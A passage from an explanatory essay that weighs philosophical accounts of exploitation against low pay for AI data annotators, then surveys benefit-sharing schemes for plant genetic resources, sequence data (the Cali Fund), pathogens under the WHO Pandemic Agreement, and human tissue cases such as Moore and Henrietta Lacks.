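A wage can also be low because there are few buyers, which economists call monopsony. In 1933 the economist Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying for labour, or anything else used in production, less than its marginal net productivity. For labour, that is roughly what one more worker adds to the value of the firm's output after other costs. Buyer power can push pay below this level because a firm that raises its offer to attract another worker may have to give everyone else the same raise. It therefore hires fewer people at a lower wage, which in the standard model is:

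$$\text{wage} = \text{value of one more worker} \times \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

ε is the percentage by which the firm's supply of workers grows when it raises pay by 1 per cent. If one more annotator would be worth $30 an hour to the firm, the wage is $24 when ε is 4 and $15 when ε is 1. It falls to $3 only if ε is one-ninth, meaning a 10 per cent raise would bring in about 1 per cent more annotators.

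So a $3 wage can have two causes. In the crowded market above, developers had filled every place, and another annotator would have added nothing. When a firm has buyer power, another annotator would add $30, but the firm doesn't hire her because it wants to keep everyone's pay down. Only the second wage is exploitative by Wertheimer's test, because the competitive price would have been higher.

It isn't clear which description fits annotation better. Mushro calls the industry a platform monopsony, in which a few dominant firms control access to wages and hours, but does not estimate ε. Mushro also describes a Venezuelan annotator who starts at 4 a.m. and may find every task gone if she logs on 15 minutes late. Her experience suggests that there are too many workers for the available tasks, because firms that held wages down through buyer power alone would want more workers at the going rate.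 Both problems could exist at once. Contracts give a better reason to suspect buyer power. Mercor, for example, bars workers for two years from working for clients it has introduced, which makes it harder for a specialist to accept a better offer.

### Need

Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, argues that a wage can be exploitative even in a competitive market. According to Snyder, everyone has some duty to help others reach a decent minimum standard of living, and people can usually choose whom to help and when. In this view, employing someone removes much of that choice. The employer profits from a particular person whose needs it can see, so it must give up as much of its gain as it reasonably can until that person reaches the minimum.

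Snyder limits what employers owe in two ways. First, an employer owes more to people who depend on it more, so a full-time employee has a stronger claim than someone hired to wash a car. Second, employers may keep enough for a flourishing life, though not a luxurious one. If raising wages would let competitors drive a firm out of business, it may pay less than a living wage, provided it looks for cheaper ways to help its workers.

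Whether $3 an hour covers the annotator's basic needs depends on where she lives. At 45 hours a week, it comes to about $585 a month, which is more than twice the minimum that Sama paid in Nairobi but far too little in most American cities. If it isn't enough, a developer that gains $27 an hour can't claim that it can't afford to pay more, although a vendor with thin margins might. Her claim on each platform also weakens if she divides her week among five, because she depends less on each. This is awkward for the industry because a company could reduce what it owes by spreading the same work over more people.

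The physician has no claim under this test, since her hospital salary already meets her needs. The refugee's claim doesn't end when she can pay the rent, because Snyder's minimum covers several aspects of a person's life. A job that damages her mental health may leave her below the minimum in one aspect even if it lifts her above the minimum in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that need and fairness are distinct. Someone can cheat a rich man over the price of his yacht, and two poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs. International human rights law also separates the two. *Exploitation Human Rights and Corporate Obligations* (Berkey 2025) cites a UN covenant that entitles workers both to fair wages and to a decent living for themselves and their families. Snyder's account therefore explains why the annotator's case is urgent better than it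 explains what a fair price would be.

### Domination

Nicholas Vrousalis holds that the central wrong of exploitation is using power over another person to enrich oneself. His *Exploitation as Domination* (2022) argues that complaints of exploitation are not basically about harm, coercion or unfairness. Dominating someone, in his sense, means getting them to act because of one's power over them. *How exploiters dominate* (2019) argues that the victim works for the exploiter without equivalent service in return, and that capitalism leaves workers to choose between dominated work and no work.

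On this account, how easily a worker can leave matters more than the exact wage. The physician can close her laptop and lose only some extra income, so the developer has little power over her. The annotator's other job pays nearly as much, which gives her some protection too, if that job really is available. The refugee has no alternative. If she keeps opening violent images because the vendor could close her account, and the vendor profits from this, she is clearly exploited in Vrousalis's sense. Doubling her pay would not change that, and might give the vendor more power over her because she would have more to lose.

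Richard Arneson, another philosopher of exploitation, has objected that people use each other's needs all the time without doing wrong. If a shop sells a sandwich to someone who buys it only because they are hungry, it is hard to see what the shopkeeper has done wrong unless the price is unfair. The objection works well when the customer has many shops to choose from, but it is weaker when a data vendor can suspend someone's only income without explanation, because that power can be objectionable even if the pay is fair.

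### Unjust background conditions

The annotator may accept $3 only because of earlier wrongs. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that a bargain is exploitative when a past injustice leaves one side with more, and the other with less, than they would otherwise have gained. If unfair trade rules or a corrupt government kept her from a $10 job, the developer is profiting from that injustice even without having caused it. If she is poor for reasons that involve no injustice, Steiner would not call the $3 exploitative, however much the developer could afford to pay.

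The refugee fits Steiner's account best, assuming the ban on her working is unjust. The physician hardly fits at all, and past injustices may even have helped her afford medical school. But an employer would find the test almost impossible to apply. Snyder points out that the employer would have to work out how colonialism, farm subsidies and discrimination affected each worker, then estimate what she would have charged in a just world.

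Iris Marion Young, a political theorist, avoided that calculation by asking who should change the conditions. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) argues that obligations of justice arise from social and economic processes that cross borders, so they aren't limited to people who share a government. Her model treats responsibility for sweatshops as shared, so assigning it does not mean isolating a culprit, as the Carnegie Council explains in its summary of her talk on the subject. The responsibility is also forward-looking, and greater for those with more power and more to gain. A developer that buys the refugee's labels would have to help improve her position, along with vendors, governments and perhaps the AI model's users. Young's model doesn't show that the refugee's $4 wage is exploitative, and each company could still say that others should act first.

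### Could a bad job be worse than no job?

All these accounts face an argument that Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. Applied to the annotator, it runs:

1. The developer would do nothing wrong by not hiring her.
2. Hiring her at $3 leaves her better off than not hiring her.
3. She consents, and nobody else suffers.
4. If leaving someone alone is permissible, then dealing with them in a way that leaves them better off, with their consent and at no one else's expense, cannot be morally worse.

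It follows that hiring her at $3 is no worse than not hiring her, and so cannot be seriously wrong. Wertheimer set out this argument but rejected it. Zwolinski used it to defend low wages in sweatshops. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiah a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics blamed Nike for paying its workers too little, but few blamed it for not helping the poorer farm workers. Similarly, a developer that replaces its annotators with a model pays them nothing, and people rarely call that exploitation.

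Zwolinski argues that critics need a principle under which dealing with people creates duties that ignoring them does not. He examines two defences of such a principle. The first is that employers are better placed to help their own workers, but he replies that anyone can send money to the poor. The second, Sample's, is that exploitation is more disrespectful than neglect. Zwolinski doubts this because neglect involves no engagement with the person. He concludes that the critics still have to make their case.

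Snyder rejects the fourth premise. He argues that relationships do create duties and that an act can be wrong even if it helps. It may be better to do nothing than to manipulate a friend into doing something for his own good. Snyder also denies that staying away makes an employer innocent. A businessman who invests elsewhere because he dislikes people of another race exploits nobody, but his attitude may be worse than that of a businessman who hires them for low pay.

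One could also reject the first premise. If leaving very poor people without work or help is worse than most of us assume, the argument makes neglect look worse and does not excuse low pay. But a duty to hire the annotator would be very demanding for a company with no previous link to her.

A more convincing reply distinguishes a worse outcome from worse conduct. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that a bad job can lead to a better outcome than no job while the employer still acts wrongly by paying unfairly. A government may have good reason to leave the wage alone if it knows that any attempt to raise it would end the job, but the developer could pay $10 an hour and still gain $20. Comparing $3 with nothing leaves that option out. The reply assumes that fairness matters apart from welfare and consent, which Faraci does not claim to prove from premises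 everyone shares. But the reply shows that one can oppose a ban on $3 jobs without approving of the employer.

Ferguson defends some low-paid bargains on different grounds. He accepts that unfair terms normally wrong someone, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. People may give their labour away or sell it at a fair price, so he sees no reason why they can't sell it for something in between. He compares this with an old smartwatch worth $75, which he was free to sell to a neighbour for $20 or give away. Fraud, coercion and pressure that ruins a person's judgment make consent invalid, but a low price alone does not.

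The physician's consent would almost certainly be valid. So would the annotator's, if she understands the job and has time to decide. The refugee's case depends on whether the developer has a duty to help her, because its threat to walk away would be coercive only if it had that duty. Ferguson thinks employers seldom do.

Ferguson's argument helps developers less than it first appears. Many annotators do not know who the client is or what the labels are for, and a person who lacks important facts may not have given valid consent. One annotator's consent also affects others. If most accept $3, anyone who holds out for $10 will lose the work. Ferguson allows that harm to third parties can make a bargain wrong, so even on his view the annotator's agreement may not be enough to justify the bargain.

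### A higher wage, safer work or a share of profit

The accounts differ most over pay. Equal division of the gain would raise the annotator's wage to $16. Snyder would require enough for a decent living, which might be much less than $16. Wertheimer would require only the amount she lost through the buyer's market power, missing information or special pressure. In a crowded market, that could be nothing.

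Whether a government should require a higher wage is a separate question. A wage floor works best where buyer power has kept pay down, because the firm can pay more and still profit. In a fully competitive market, the firm might have no profit to give up. The developer in the example could afford $10, but Zwolinski warns that companies may respond to a wage floor by moving to a cheaper country or hiring more skilled people at the higher wage. Annotation needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so companies can move it more easily than a factory.

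Safer work has broader support. Snyder says that firms that truly cannot afford a living wage should look for cheaper improvements, such as Adidas's better fire escapes and Levi Strauss's subsidised meals. For the refugee, these might be paid breaks from violent images and the right to change tasks without losing income. Even Zwolinski, who does not think low wages are exploitative, says a manager who threatened to dismiss a pregnant worker if she sought medical help was exploiting her, because such abuse violates the worker's rights. A vendor that punished the refugee for seeing a doctor could be accused of the same thing. Higher pay for violent images would not make them less harmful. Research ethicists also worry about undue inducement, in which an offer tempts people to take unreasonable risks.

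On Vrousalis's account, the remedy is to limit employers' power over workers, for example with a right to appeal against suspension or to organise without losing work. Young's account implies changes that no single employer can make, including letting refugees take ordinary jobs. Neither remedy has to cost much per label, but both would reduce vendors' control over their workers.

None of these accounts requires a share of later profit. Equal division comes closest, because the $30 was only what the developer expected the work to be worth. If the work turned out to be worth $60 an hour, the total gain would be $58, and the annotator's $1 would be less than 2 per cent of it. A share would correct this without a new negotiation. But it would pay nothing if the model failed, and someone who needs rent money this month can't afford to trade wages for a chance of later profit. The physician could,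 but she has the weakest claim to being exploited. The case for a share must therefore rest mainly on what people contribute to a model.

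## Benefit sharing in biodiversity and pathogen law

For more than thirty years, governments have tried to give the suppliers of plants, animals and microbes a share of what companies earn from these organisms. The results show how much money such schemes raise, who receives it and how companies respond. Governments adopted the main treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), in May 1992, and it has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The United States signed but never ratified it.

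### The bargain of 1992

In the 1980s an international agreement treated plant genetic resources as a common heritage of humankind, free for anyone to use. Dauda and Dierickx (2013), in *Benefit sharing*, describe why developing countries turned against this idea. Free use mainly helped those with the laboratories to exploit the plants. Collectors from richer countries could take plants without permission and owed nothing if the plants led to a product, a practice critics call biopiracy.

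The Convention replaced free use of genetic resources with negotiated access. Suppose a drug company wants to study a bark that people in Peru use against fever. Because Peru has sovereign rights over its genetic resources, the company must tell the Peruvian authorities what it plans to do and get their permission before it collects anything. The Convention calls this prior informed consent. The two sides then negotiate a contract, known as mutually agreed terms, which sets out what Peru will receive. This can be money, such as a fee or a royalty, or benefits in kind, such as training, equipment or cheap medicine.

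If Peru's contract were for $50,000 on signing and 2 per cent of sales, a drug that sold $40 million a year would bring the country $800,000 annually. If the bark produced no drug, as happens with most such leads, Peru would receive only the $50,000.

Peru could police collectors on its own territory but had little power over a company that sold the drug in Germany. The Nagoya Protocol, which the Convention's parties adopted in 2010, was meant to address that problem. Each country that joins must make sure people who use genetic resources within its borders obtained them with consent and on agreed terms. Countries must also designate checkpoints, such as patent offices, where users disclose what they accessed and where they got it. The Protocol calls for the consent of indigenous and local communities when a company wants to use their traditional knowledge.

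Dauda and Dierickx trace the bargain to justice in exchange, which requires a fair balance between what each side gives and receives. But neither treaty sets a fair return. Both leave it to negotiation, so a country with few other offers may accept a small share, much as an annotator with few other offers accepts $3 an hour. Sovereignty also belongs to the state, which might not pass the money on to the people who looked after the plant. In 1995 the parties decided to exclude human genetic material from the Convention, so research with human participants follows different rules.

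### Hoodia and rooibos

Two South African plants show how benefit sharing works when the supplier is a community. Hoodia is a succulent that the San, the region's oldest hunter-gatherer peoples, chewed to hold off hunger and thirst. Without asking the San, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds in the 1990s and licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a British company. Phytopharm brought in Pfizer, which hoped to make a slimming drug.

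After the press reported the deal in 2001, CSIR negotiated with the South African San Council. Under their 2003 agreement, the San would receive 6 per cent of CSIR's royalties and 8 per cent of its milestone payments, which a licensee makes when a product reaches a set stage of development. These were percentages of CSIR's income, and CSIR would receive only a small part of the sales. If a hoodia product had sold $100 million a year and CSIR had received a 3 per cent royalty (an invented rate), the San would have received $180,000 a year, or 0.18 per cent of sales.

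The San never received any royalties. Pfizer withdrew in 2003, and its successor, Unilever, gave up in 2008 over doubts about safety and effectiveness. By then the San had received well under a million rand, all from milestone payments. Meanwhile, other traders sold hoodia pills and powders around the world without a licence from CSIR, and the 2003 agreement did not bind them.

It was also unclear who should speak for the people who knew about hoodia. The council that signed the agreement was South African, but most San live in Botswana and Namibia. San organisations in the three countries settled this by agreeing to share the proceeds. The Nama, a neighbouring people who had also used hoodia, were not part of that arrangement.

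Rooibos tea was already a large industry when the San claimed a share of it. The plant grows commercially only in and around the Cederberg mountains of western South Africa. A 2014 study for the South African government concluded that the traditional knowledge behind the tea belonged to the San and the Khoi. The industry disputed this, but in 2019, after about nine years of talks, it agreed to a levy of 1.5 per cent of the farm-gate price, the price processors pay farmers for the raw crop.

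The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000, which the San and Khoi divided equally. The levy is 1.5 per cent of the crop's farm-gate value, which implies a crop worth about 813 million rand. The tea sells for far more in shops, so the levy is a much smaller fraction of the final price. It still raised far more money than hoodia did, because it covers the whole rooibos crop and doesn't depend on a patent or a successful new product.

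The levy did not end the argument over representation. Small-scale farmers in the Cederberg, many of Khoi or San descent, complained that national councils had negotiated over knowledge that the farmers' own families had kept in use. A levy on the crop makes it easy to calculate what the industry owes, but it doesn't help decide between a national council and a village that both claim to represent the same people.

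### Why sequence data broke the model

The 1992 bargain depends on control over a physical thing. Peru can refuse to let a collector leave with the bark, but it can't control the plant's genetic sequence once a scientist has put it in a public database. Anyone can then download the sequence, usually without asking permission or signing anything, and use it without access to the plant. Lawyers and diplomats call such genetic data digital sequence information (DSI).

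Tracing is as hard as control. In a hypothetical case, a company wants an enzyme to clean clothes in cold water. Its software compares 8,000 related sequences from bacteria and designs an enzyme that matches none of them. The samples came from dozens of countries, some records do not name a country, and many of the bacteria live in several places. If the company set aside $100,000 for the suppliers and divided it equally among the sequences, each sequence would earn $12.50, which is less than it would cost to find the right recipient. If one country demanded a higher price, the company could use a similar sequence from somewhere else.

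Treating all the sequences equally would also be arbitrary, because a few might have influenced the design and the rest might have had no effect on it. One annotator's labels are hard to price for a similar reason.

Closing the databases would restore countries' control but would hinder medicine and conservation, which rely on comparing sequences from many places. Countries therefore looked for a way to keep access free but charge for later commercial use, without tracing each product to a particular sequence.

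### The Cali Fund

The parties to the CBD set the terms of a fund that draws on whole industries in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), at their sixteenth meeting in Cali, Colombia. The fund opened in February 2025. It asks companies in sectors that rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant and animal breeding, for 1 per cent of their annual profit or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Half of the money is for needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

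The two rates produce the same bill when a company's profit is 10 per cent of its revenue. A drug maker with $1 billion in revenue and $250 million in profit would owe $2.5 million on profit but $1 million on revenue. A seed company with the same revenue and $40 million in profit would owe $400,000 on profit but $1 million on revenue. A company free to choose would pick the cheaper basis, so the fund would lose most from the most profitable companies.

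Small companies are exempt. Inf'OGM, a French news service on biotechnology and seeds, lists thresholds of $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average profit. It also points out that public laboratories use sequence data and then license the resulting patents to industry, so part of the commercial value passes through bodies with no profit to share.

The payments are voluntary. A planning document for the fund raised the possibility of $1 billion a year, which would require companies with a combined revenue of $1 trillion to contribute 0.1 per cent of it. By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, lists the three contributors: the British companies Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and E-BIOM of Belgium ($1,085). Two others had pledged a total of $3,571.

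If these companies paid 0.1 per cent of their revenue, the largest has a turnover of about $5 million, far below the threshold at which the fund expects payment. At that rate, a company with a turnover of $50 million would owe $50,000, seven times everything the fund had received. The companies the fund was designed to charge had apparently paid nothing.

### Why companies have not paid

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Economists call it free riding when a company benefits from other companies' contributions without making its own. Suppose ten companies each owe $1 million, and every $1 million spent on conservation is eventually worth $200,000 to each of them because it preserves organisms they may want to study. If all ten pay, each spends $1 million and gains $2 million. But a company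 that drops out saves $1 million and loses only $200,000, whatever the others do. Each company therefore has a reason not to pay, although all ten would be better off if everyone paid than if no one did.

Laws could remove that temptation by charging every company. The decision that created the fund invites governments to adopt measures to encourage payment, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had passed such a law or was discussing one. A government that acted alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

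Companies give other reasons. The drug industry's international federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing laws and rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers use sequence data to discover medicines. According to WWF-India, companies mainly want safeguards on how the fund spends the money. They also fear paying twice, because a government could also demand payment under national law from a company that had already contributed to the fund.

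The fear of double payment has some basis. Ramakrishnan (2024) reports in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* that when the parties adopted the scheme in 2024, India won late amendments that helped developing countries keep their sovereign rights over genetic resources. Companies want one payment to settle every claim, but many supplier countries want the fund in addition to their existing rights, which they have little reason to give up if they doubt the fund will ever pay out.

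This does not prove that companies would contribute if governments met their objections, since a company that preferred not to pay would also have reason to ask for better rules. Landry cautions against judging the fund's prospects by its small total, because governments have yet to create the conditions for it to succeed. But the free-rider problem would remain however much the safeguards improved, which makes it the more serious obstacle.

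### The Yerevan conference

Governments discussed the fund again at the Convention's seventeenth meeting (COP17) in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Three days before the meeting ended, ministers still disagreed about the fund's basic features. In the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the meeting's president asked them whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use sequence data, whether to issue certificates to contributors immediately, and whether to start distributing money before experts had refined the formula.

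How much a company owes depends heavily on which revenue is counted. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a cosmetics company with $2 billion in revenue, including $100 million from products based on sequence data, would owe $2 million if all its revenue counted and $100,000 if only revenue from those products did. The narrower rule seems fairer to the company, but it would revive the tracing problem, because someone would have to decide which products had used sequence data and the company would hold most of the evidence.

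Countries signed off on all the major texts at Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on sequence data, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, shows the state of the negotiations, although delegates could still amend it before adoption. The draft reaffirms the rates of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue but does not make them compulsory. Under the draft, a further study and a new working group would take up the dispute over products, and governments and others would be asked what counts as "direct and indirect use" of the data.

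The draft would let the fund's steering committee issue certificates each year on an interim basis, and only to users who pay money. A certificate protects a company from having to pay twice only if national authorities accept it. The draft merely invites governments to explain what they would need to recognise one, so that risk would remain.

The draft would also let the committee distribute money before the next meeting, but only if the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held in October. The formula would divide $150 million as follows.

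| Recipients | Basis for dividing the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and countries in transition | Equal shares | $15 million |
| Developing countries and countries in transition | Larger shares for poorer countries | $7.5 million |
| Developing countries and countries in transition | Score on a biodiversity index | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | Same formula, country by country | $67.5 million |
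| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Reserved share | $7.5 million |

This formula bases payments on the protection of nature and, to a smaller degree, on poverty, regardless of whose organisms companies have used. A forest people could receive money even if nobody had sequenced a plant from their land, while a community whose bacteria had led to a profitable enzyme would get nothing extra. Payments to communities could go through governments, directly to institutions the communities choose, or both, in line with national law. A government that distrusts its indigenous population could use the national law condition to keep control of the money.

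Civil-society groups also worried about control of the data. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of such groups, warned that the scheme must not become another way to extract and sell genetic resources without consent. It wanted supplier countries and communities to have a real say in how people generate and use sequence data, which payments from a global fund would not give them.

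The working group would report to the next meeting, in Ecuador in 2028. CBD's press release *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that announcements at Yerevan included nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding, and it does not mention the Cali Fund.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Health negotiators are trying to build a scheme with more bargaining power. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) framework for influenza. Under it, manufacturers that receive samples from WHO's laboratory network sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other help.

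The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this approach to other dangerous pathogens through an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its production available to WHO as it was made, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

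Vaccine doses suit the needs of the countries that supply virus samples. During a pandemic, a country may be unable to buy vaccine at any price because richer countries have already ordered the supply, so a royalty that arrived years later would be little use to it. Providing doses also avoids the argument over what share of a company's profit is owed for one virus sample.

But governments have not agreed on the annex, and countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they do. On 22 May 2026 they extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two plans before them in July, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts with users and a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate. They differ on where to keep samples and data, under what conditions laboratories may share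 them, and when a company's obligations begin.

It matters when those obligations begin, because sequence data travels quickly. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, and did not need a sample. If a duty arises only when a company receives a physical sample, a company in Moderna's position would owe nothing. If it arises when someone downloads a sequence, databases would have to identify their users and make them accept terms, which many scientists would resist in an emergency.

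More than 80 countries, mostly African and other developing countries, also pressed for standard contracts. Negotiators disagree over whether to write these into the annex or let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. The September round ended without consensus on which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover, though Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported that delegates thought their positions were getting closer. In November, negotiators repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

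### Tracing, compulsion and eligibility

| Scheme | What creates the duty to pay | Why companies would pay | Who receives the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoodia | CSIR's income from one patent | Contract, after bad publicity | San organisations in three countries |
| Rooibos | Every purchase of the raw crop | South African permit law | San and Khoi trusts |
| Cali Fund | Revenue or profit in certain industries | Goodwill, and perhaps a certificate | Countries and communities, by formula |
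| WHO annex (proposed) | Access to pathogens or their sequences | Contract in return for access | Countries that need the products |

A scheme that traces each product to its source can pay the right people, but it is expensive to run and pays nothing when the product fails. The rooibos agreement and the Cali Fund avoid these problems by basing payments on figures that companies already record, which are crop weight and price for rooibos and revenue for the Cali Fund. This weakens the link to justice in exchange. Under the Cali formula, a company can pay without knowing whose sequences it used, and a community can receive money without having supplied any. Conservation is a good reason for such transfers, but it is different from repaying a supplier, and drug companies are entitled to ask which of these purposes their payments serve.

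Making payment compulsory seems to matter more than the rate. Rooibos tea grows in only one part of South Africa, but the industry's first payment was about a hundred times what the Cali Fund collected worldwide in twenty months. South African law requires a benefit-sharing agreement before the government will grant certain permits to use native species commercially, and the rooibos industry could not avoid the law by moving its farms abroad. Users of sequence data can work anywhere, so a company that paid could not be confident that its rivals were paying too unless all users faced the same charge in most large markets or would lose access to something they need by not paying.

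Tracing and compulsion do not settle who is eligible. The San settled this by agreeing among themselves to share the money across borders, which they could do because they already had organisations that could negotiate. The Cali formula divides money between countries with some precision, but within each country someone has to decide which groups count as communities and who may sign for them. Where no accepted body exists, a scheme must either help people create one, which takes years, or let the government choose, which may leave out the people the scheme was supposed to pay.

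## Benefit sharing in human genetics and community research

The treaties on plants and microbes do not cover human blood, tissue or DNA, so ethicists had to work out separately what is owed to the people who supply these materials. The most widely used definition comes from the philosopher Doris Schroeder, who in 2007 described benefit sharing as giving part of the advantages or profits made from human genetic resources to those who provided them, "to achieve justice in exchange". Under her definition, the benefits should go especially to people who might otherwise lack access to the resulting health care, and they must not be unethical inducements to take part. Twelve of the articles in *A scoping review of considerations and practices for benefit sharing in biobanking* defined or described the term, and seven of those used a version of Schroeder's wording.

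The definition combines two aims that can conflict. A rich patient whose tumour leads to a profitable drug has a strong claim to something in return but little need, while a poor villager whose blood sample led to no profit may badly need help. In a later handbook chapter, *Benefit Sharing* (2019), Schroeder separates fairness in exchange, which gives contributors something in return, from distributive fairness, which lets people share in the gains of science whether or not they took part.

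The Ethics Committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, had already argued in its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000) that everyone should have access to the benefits of genetic research. It reasoned that all people have essentially the same genome, which makes it the common heritage of humanity. The committee also concluded that companies should give perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work, though none of this money would have to go to the people whose DNA they had studied.

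The committee thought participants should receive thanks, a summary of the results and reimbursement for their time, inconvenience and expenses, but no financial gain. If a small group with an unusual gene helped researchers, any benefits could go to all its members, because paying only those who gave samples might divide the group.

Developing countries had already rejected HUGO's premise for plants because it favoured whoever had laboratories. The same objection applies to human DNA if a company can take samples freely and then patent what it finds. HUGO proposed the levy to address this problem, but only as a recommendation. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported at the time that Bartha Knoppers, who chaired the committee, acknowledged that HUGO had no legal force.

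### Samples as gifts

Researchers traditionally treated human samples as gifts. Consent forms usually told donors to expect no money, and donors kept no rights over their samples or over what researchers learned from them, as Andanda and Cook Lucas explain in *Majengo HIV/AIDS Research Case* (2007). Some donors also saw their samples as gifts. A Kenyan woman who gave blood for HIV research said that a resulting cure "can help the whole world".

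Human samples were treated differently from plants for good reasons. A government that controls a forest can plausibly claim to own the trees, but few people would accept that it owns its citizens' DNA. Many people also object to trade in body parts, and ethicists feared that payment would lead poor people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

The gift model became harder to defend as research became commercial. By 2000, private industry was spending more on genetic research than governments, according to HUGO's committee. Donors were then often the only people involved who were not paid. If the resulting medicines went mainly to richer countries, poor donors were in effect subsidising wealthier patients.

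Some ethicists responded by defending modest payments. Christine Grady argued that paying participants for their time and effort can express respect and appreciation. Tod Chambers replied that payment turns the participant into a commodity. Their dispute is about payment for taking part, however, and someone who agrees with Grady could still think that donors have no claim to later profits.

Ewuoso, Sudoi and Kamuya (2022), in *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective*, argue that researchers should give something back to sample donors, but they do not treat the sample as a sale. In the African moral philosophy they draw on, a person becomes more fully human by caring for others and returning the good that others do. Donors have cooperated with researchers, so researchers should respond with similar goodwill, especially when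 a donor has a serious need that the researchers could meet. Ewuoso and colleagues accept that this duty has limits and may give way to the duty to advance science. Their account is less useful for setting how much researchers owe, but it explains why they might owe a sick, poor donor more than a healthy, rich one, which a theory of fair exchange cannot easily do.

No single rule replaced the practice of treating donated samples and data as gifts. Courts gave patients some rights to information, and a few patient groups negotiated their own rights before donating.

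### What patients control after giving a sample

In 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. For years afterwards his doctor, David Golde, had him travel from Seattle to give more blood and other samples, without telling him they had commercial value. Golde and the university patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

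Moore sued, claiming that they had taken his property. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that he did not own the cells once they had left his body. The judges worried that scientists who had done nothing wrong would face lawsuits over any sample with an uncertain history. But the court also ruled that a doctor must tell a patient about any research or financial interest that might affect the doctor's judgment. Moore could therefore sue over what Golde had hidden from him, but could not claim a share of the profits as an owner.

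Stanley Mosk, one of the dissenting judges, pointed out that a right to information might do little for patients. It lets them refuse, but does not entitle them to consent on condition that they share the proceeds. To win damages, they must also show that a reasonable person who knew the truth would have refused, and few people with leukaemia would turn down an operation because their doctor might profit from it.

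The families in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003) had children with Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. They recruited a researcher to look for the gene, supplied tissue, raised money and helped to find other families. They expected testing to be cheap and widely available, but after the researcher found the gene, the hospital that employed him patented it, charged royalties on tests and limited which laboratories could offer them.

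A federal judge in Florida rejected their claim to own the samples and declined to hold researchers to the duty doctors have to disclose financial interests. He allowed a claim of unjust enrichment, meaning that someone has kept a benefit at another's expense when fairness requires them to pay for it. Under the settlement that followed, the hospital could still collect royalties on clinical tests, but scientists looking for a cure could use the gene without paying.

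Sharon and Patrick Terry got a better result by negotiating earlier. Their two children have pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE), a rare inherited disease that damages the skin, eyes and blood vessels. In 1995 the couple founded PXE International, which collected blood and tissue from affected families and required researchers to agree to share any patent rights before using the samples. Sharon Terry became a co-inventor on the patent for the gene. According to *Access and use of human tissues from the developing world* (Emerson, Singer and Upshur, 2011), the organisation also raised money through deals with commercial researchers.

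The Canavan families cared at least as much about the cause, but they had given their samples without a contract. PXE International could bargain because researchers had few other places to find patients with such a rare disease. People with a common condition like high blood pressure would find it much harder to bargain, since a researcher who disliked their terms could recruit someone else.

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge, and her family never had a chance to negotiate. She died at 31, but her cells, known as HeLa, became the first human cells to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory and contributed to the polio vaccine, among other things. Her relatives received no compensation before their first settlement, with the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, according to Fortune's *Family of Henrietta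 Lacks settles with Thermo Fisher cloned cells* (2023).

Novartis, a Swiss drug company, settled with Henrietta Lacks's estate in early 2026. The estate had demanded all of Novartis's net profit from HeLa cells, but both sides kept the settlement terms secret, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her stolen cells* (2026). Suits against two other companies, Viatris and Ultragenyx, were still pending then, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman*.

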